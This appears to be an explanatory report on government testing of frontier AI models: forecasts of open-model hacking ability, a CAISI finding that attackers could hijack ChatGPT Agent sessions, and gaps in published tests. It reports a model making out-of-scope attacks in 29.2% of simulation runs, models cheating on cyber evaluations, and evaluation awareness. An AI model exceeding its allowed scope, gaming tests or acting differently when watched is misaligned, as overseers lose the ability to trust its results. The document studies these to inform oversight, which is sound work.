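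Haigh used a lag of 4 to 6 months to predict that open models would probably match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Counting from Astra's release, that would mean between January and March. The estimate is useful for planning but shaky as a forecast, because the AI Security Institute had warned in July that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Astra was another large jump.

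### A flaw that OpenAI fixed

In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf, and found two that were previously unknown. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could in some circumstances have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI says that its work with CAISI and UK AISI resolved vulnerabilities like these and strengthened its safeguards.

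CAISI's staff at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They found a way past those protections only after further analysis. A tester with a few days' access might have stopped before then and reported in good faith that the protections worked.

CAISI had early access to the product, but it did the attack testing on the released version with protections on, so the result applied directly to something people were using. The account of the fix comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the episode as a success. Even so, a government test that ends with a repaired product does more immediate good than one that ends with a correct estimate of a model's hacking ability.

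### What the published tests leave out

UK AISI removed OpenAI's classifiers for the simulation, so the results don't show how often Astra would carry out out-of-scope attacks in the product that customers use. Astra made such attacks in 29.2% of runs. With the classifiers on, that rate would have fallen to about 1.5% if they stopped 95% of the attacks, or to 14.6% if they stopped only half.

The models may also have known that they were in a simulation, which UK AISI called the main limitation of its Astra results. A model might behave better because it suspects someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. This will be a larger problem with newer models, since thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

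Cheating affects capability scores too. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An institute therefore has to decide, as METR did with Sol, whether to count an answer that a model got by breaking the rules.

The public sees only what an institute chooses to release, and sensitive results are the most likely to stay private. UK AISI's list of posts from January to late October 2026 includes several hacking tests of named frontier models, but nothing similar on how much those models would help someone make a biological weapon. The institute may have done such tests and shared the results only with developers and ministers. The public has no detailed government result to compare with OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biological and chemical capabilities.

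No published government test covers a whole framework. UK AISI's results on Zero Energy, for example, are evidence only about OpenAI's cybersecurity rating for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also rated the model High for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level, but Zero Energy doesn't show whether the model could speed up AI research. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards were strong enough for a Critical model.
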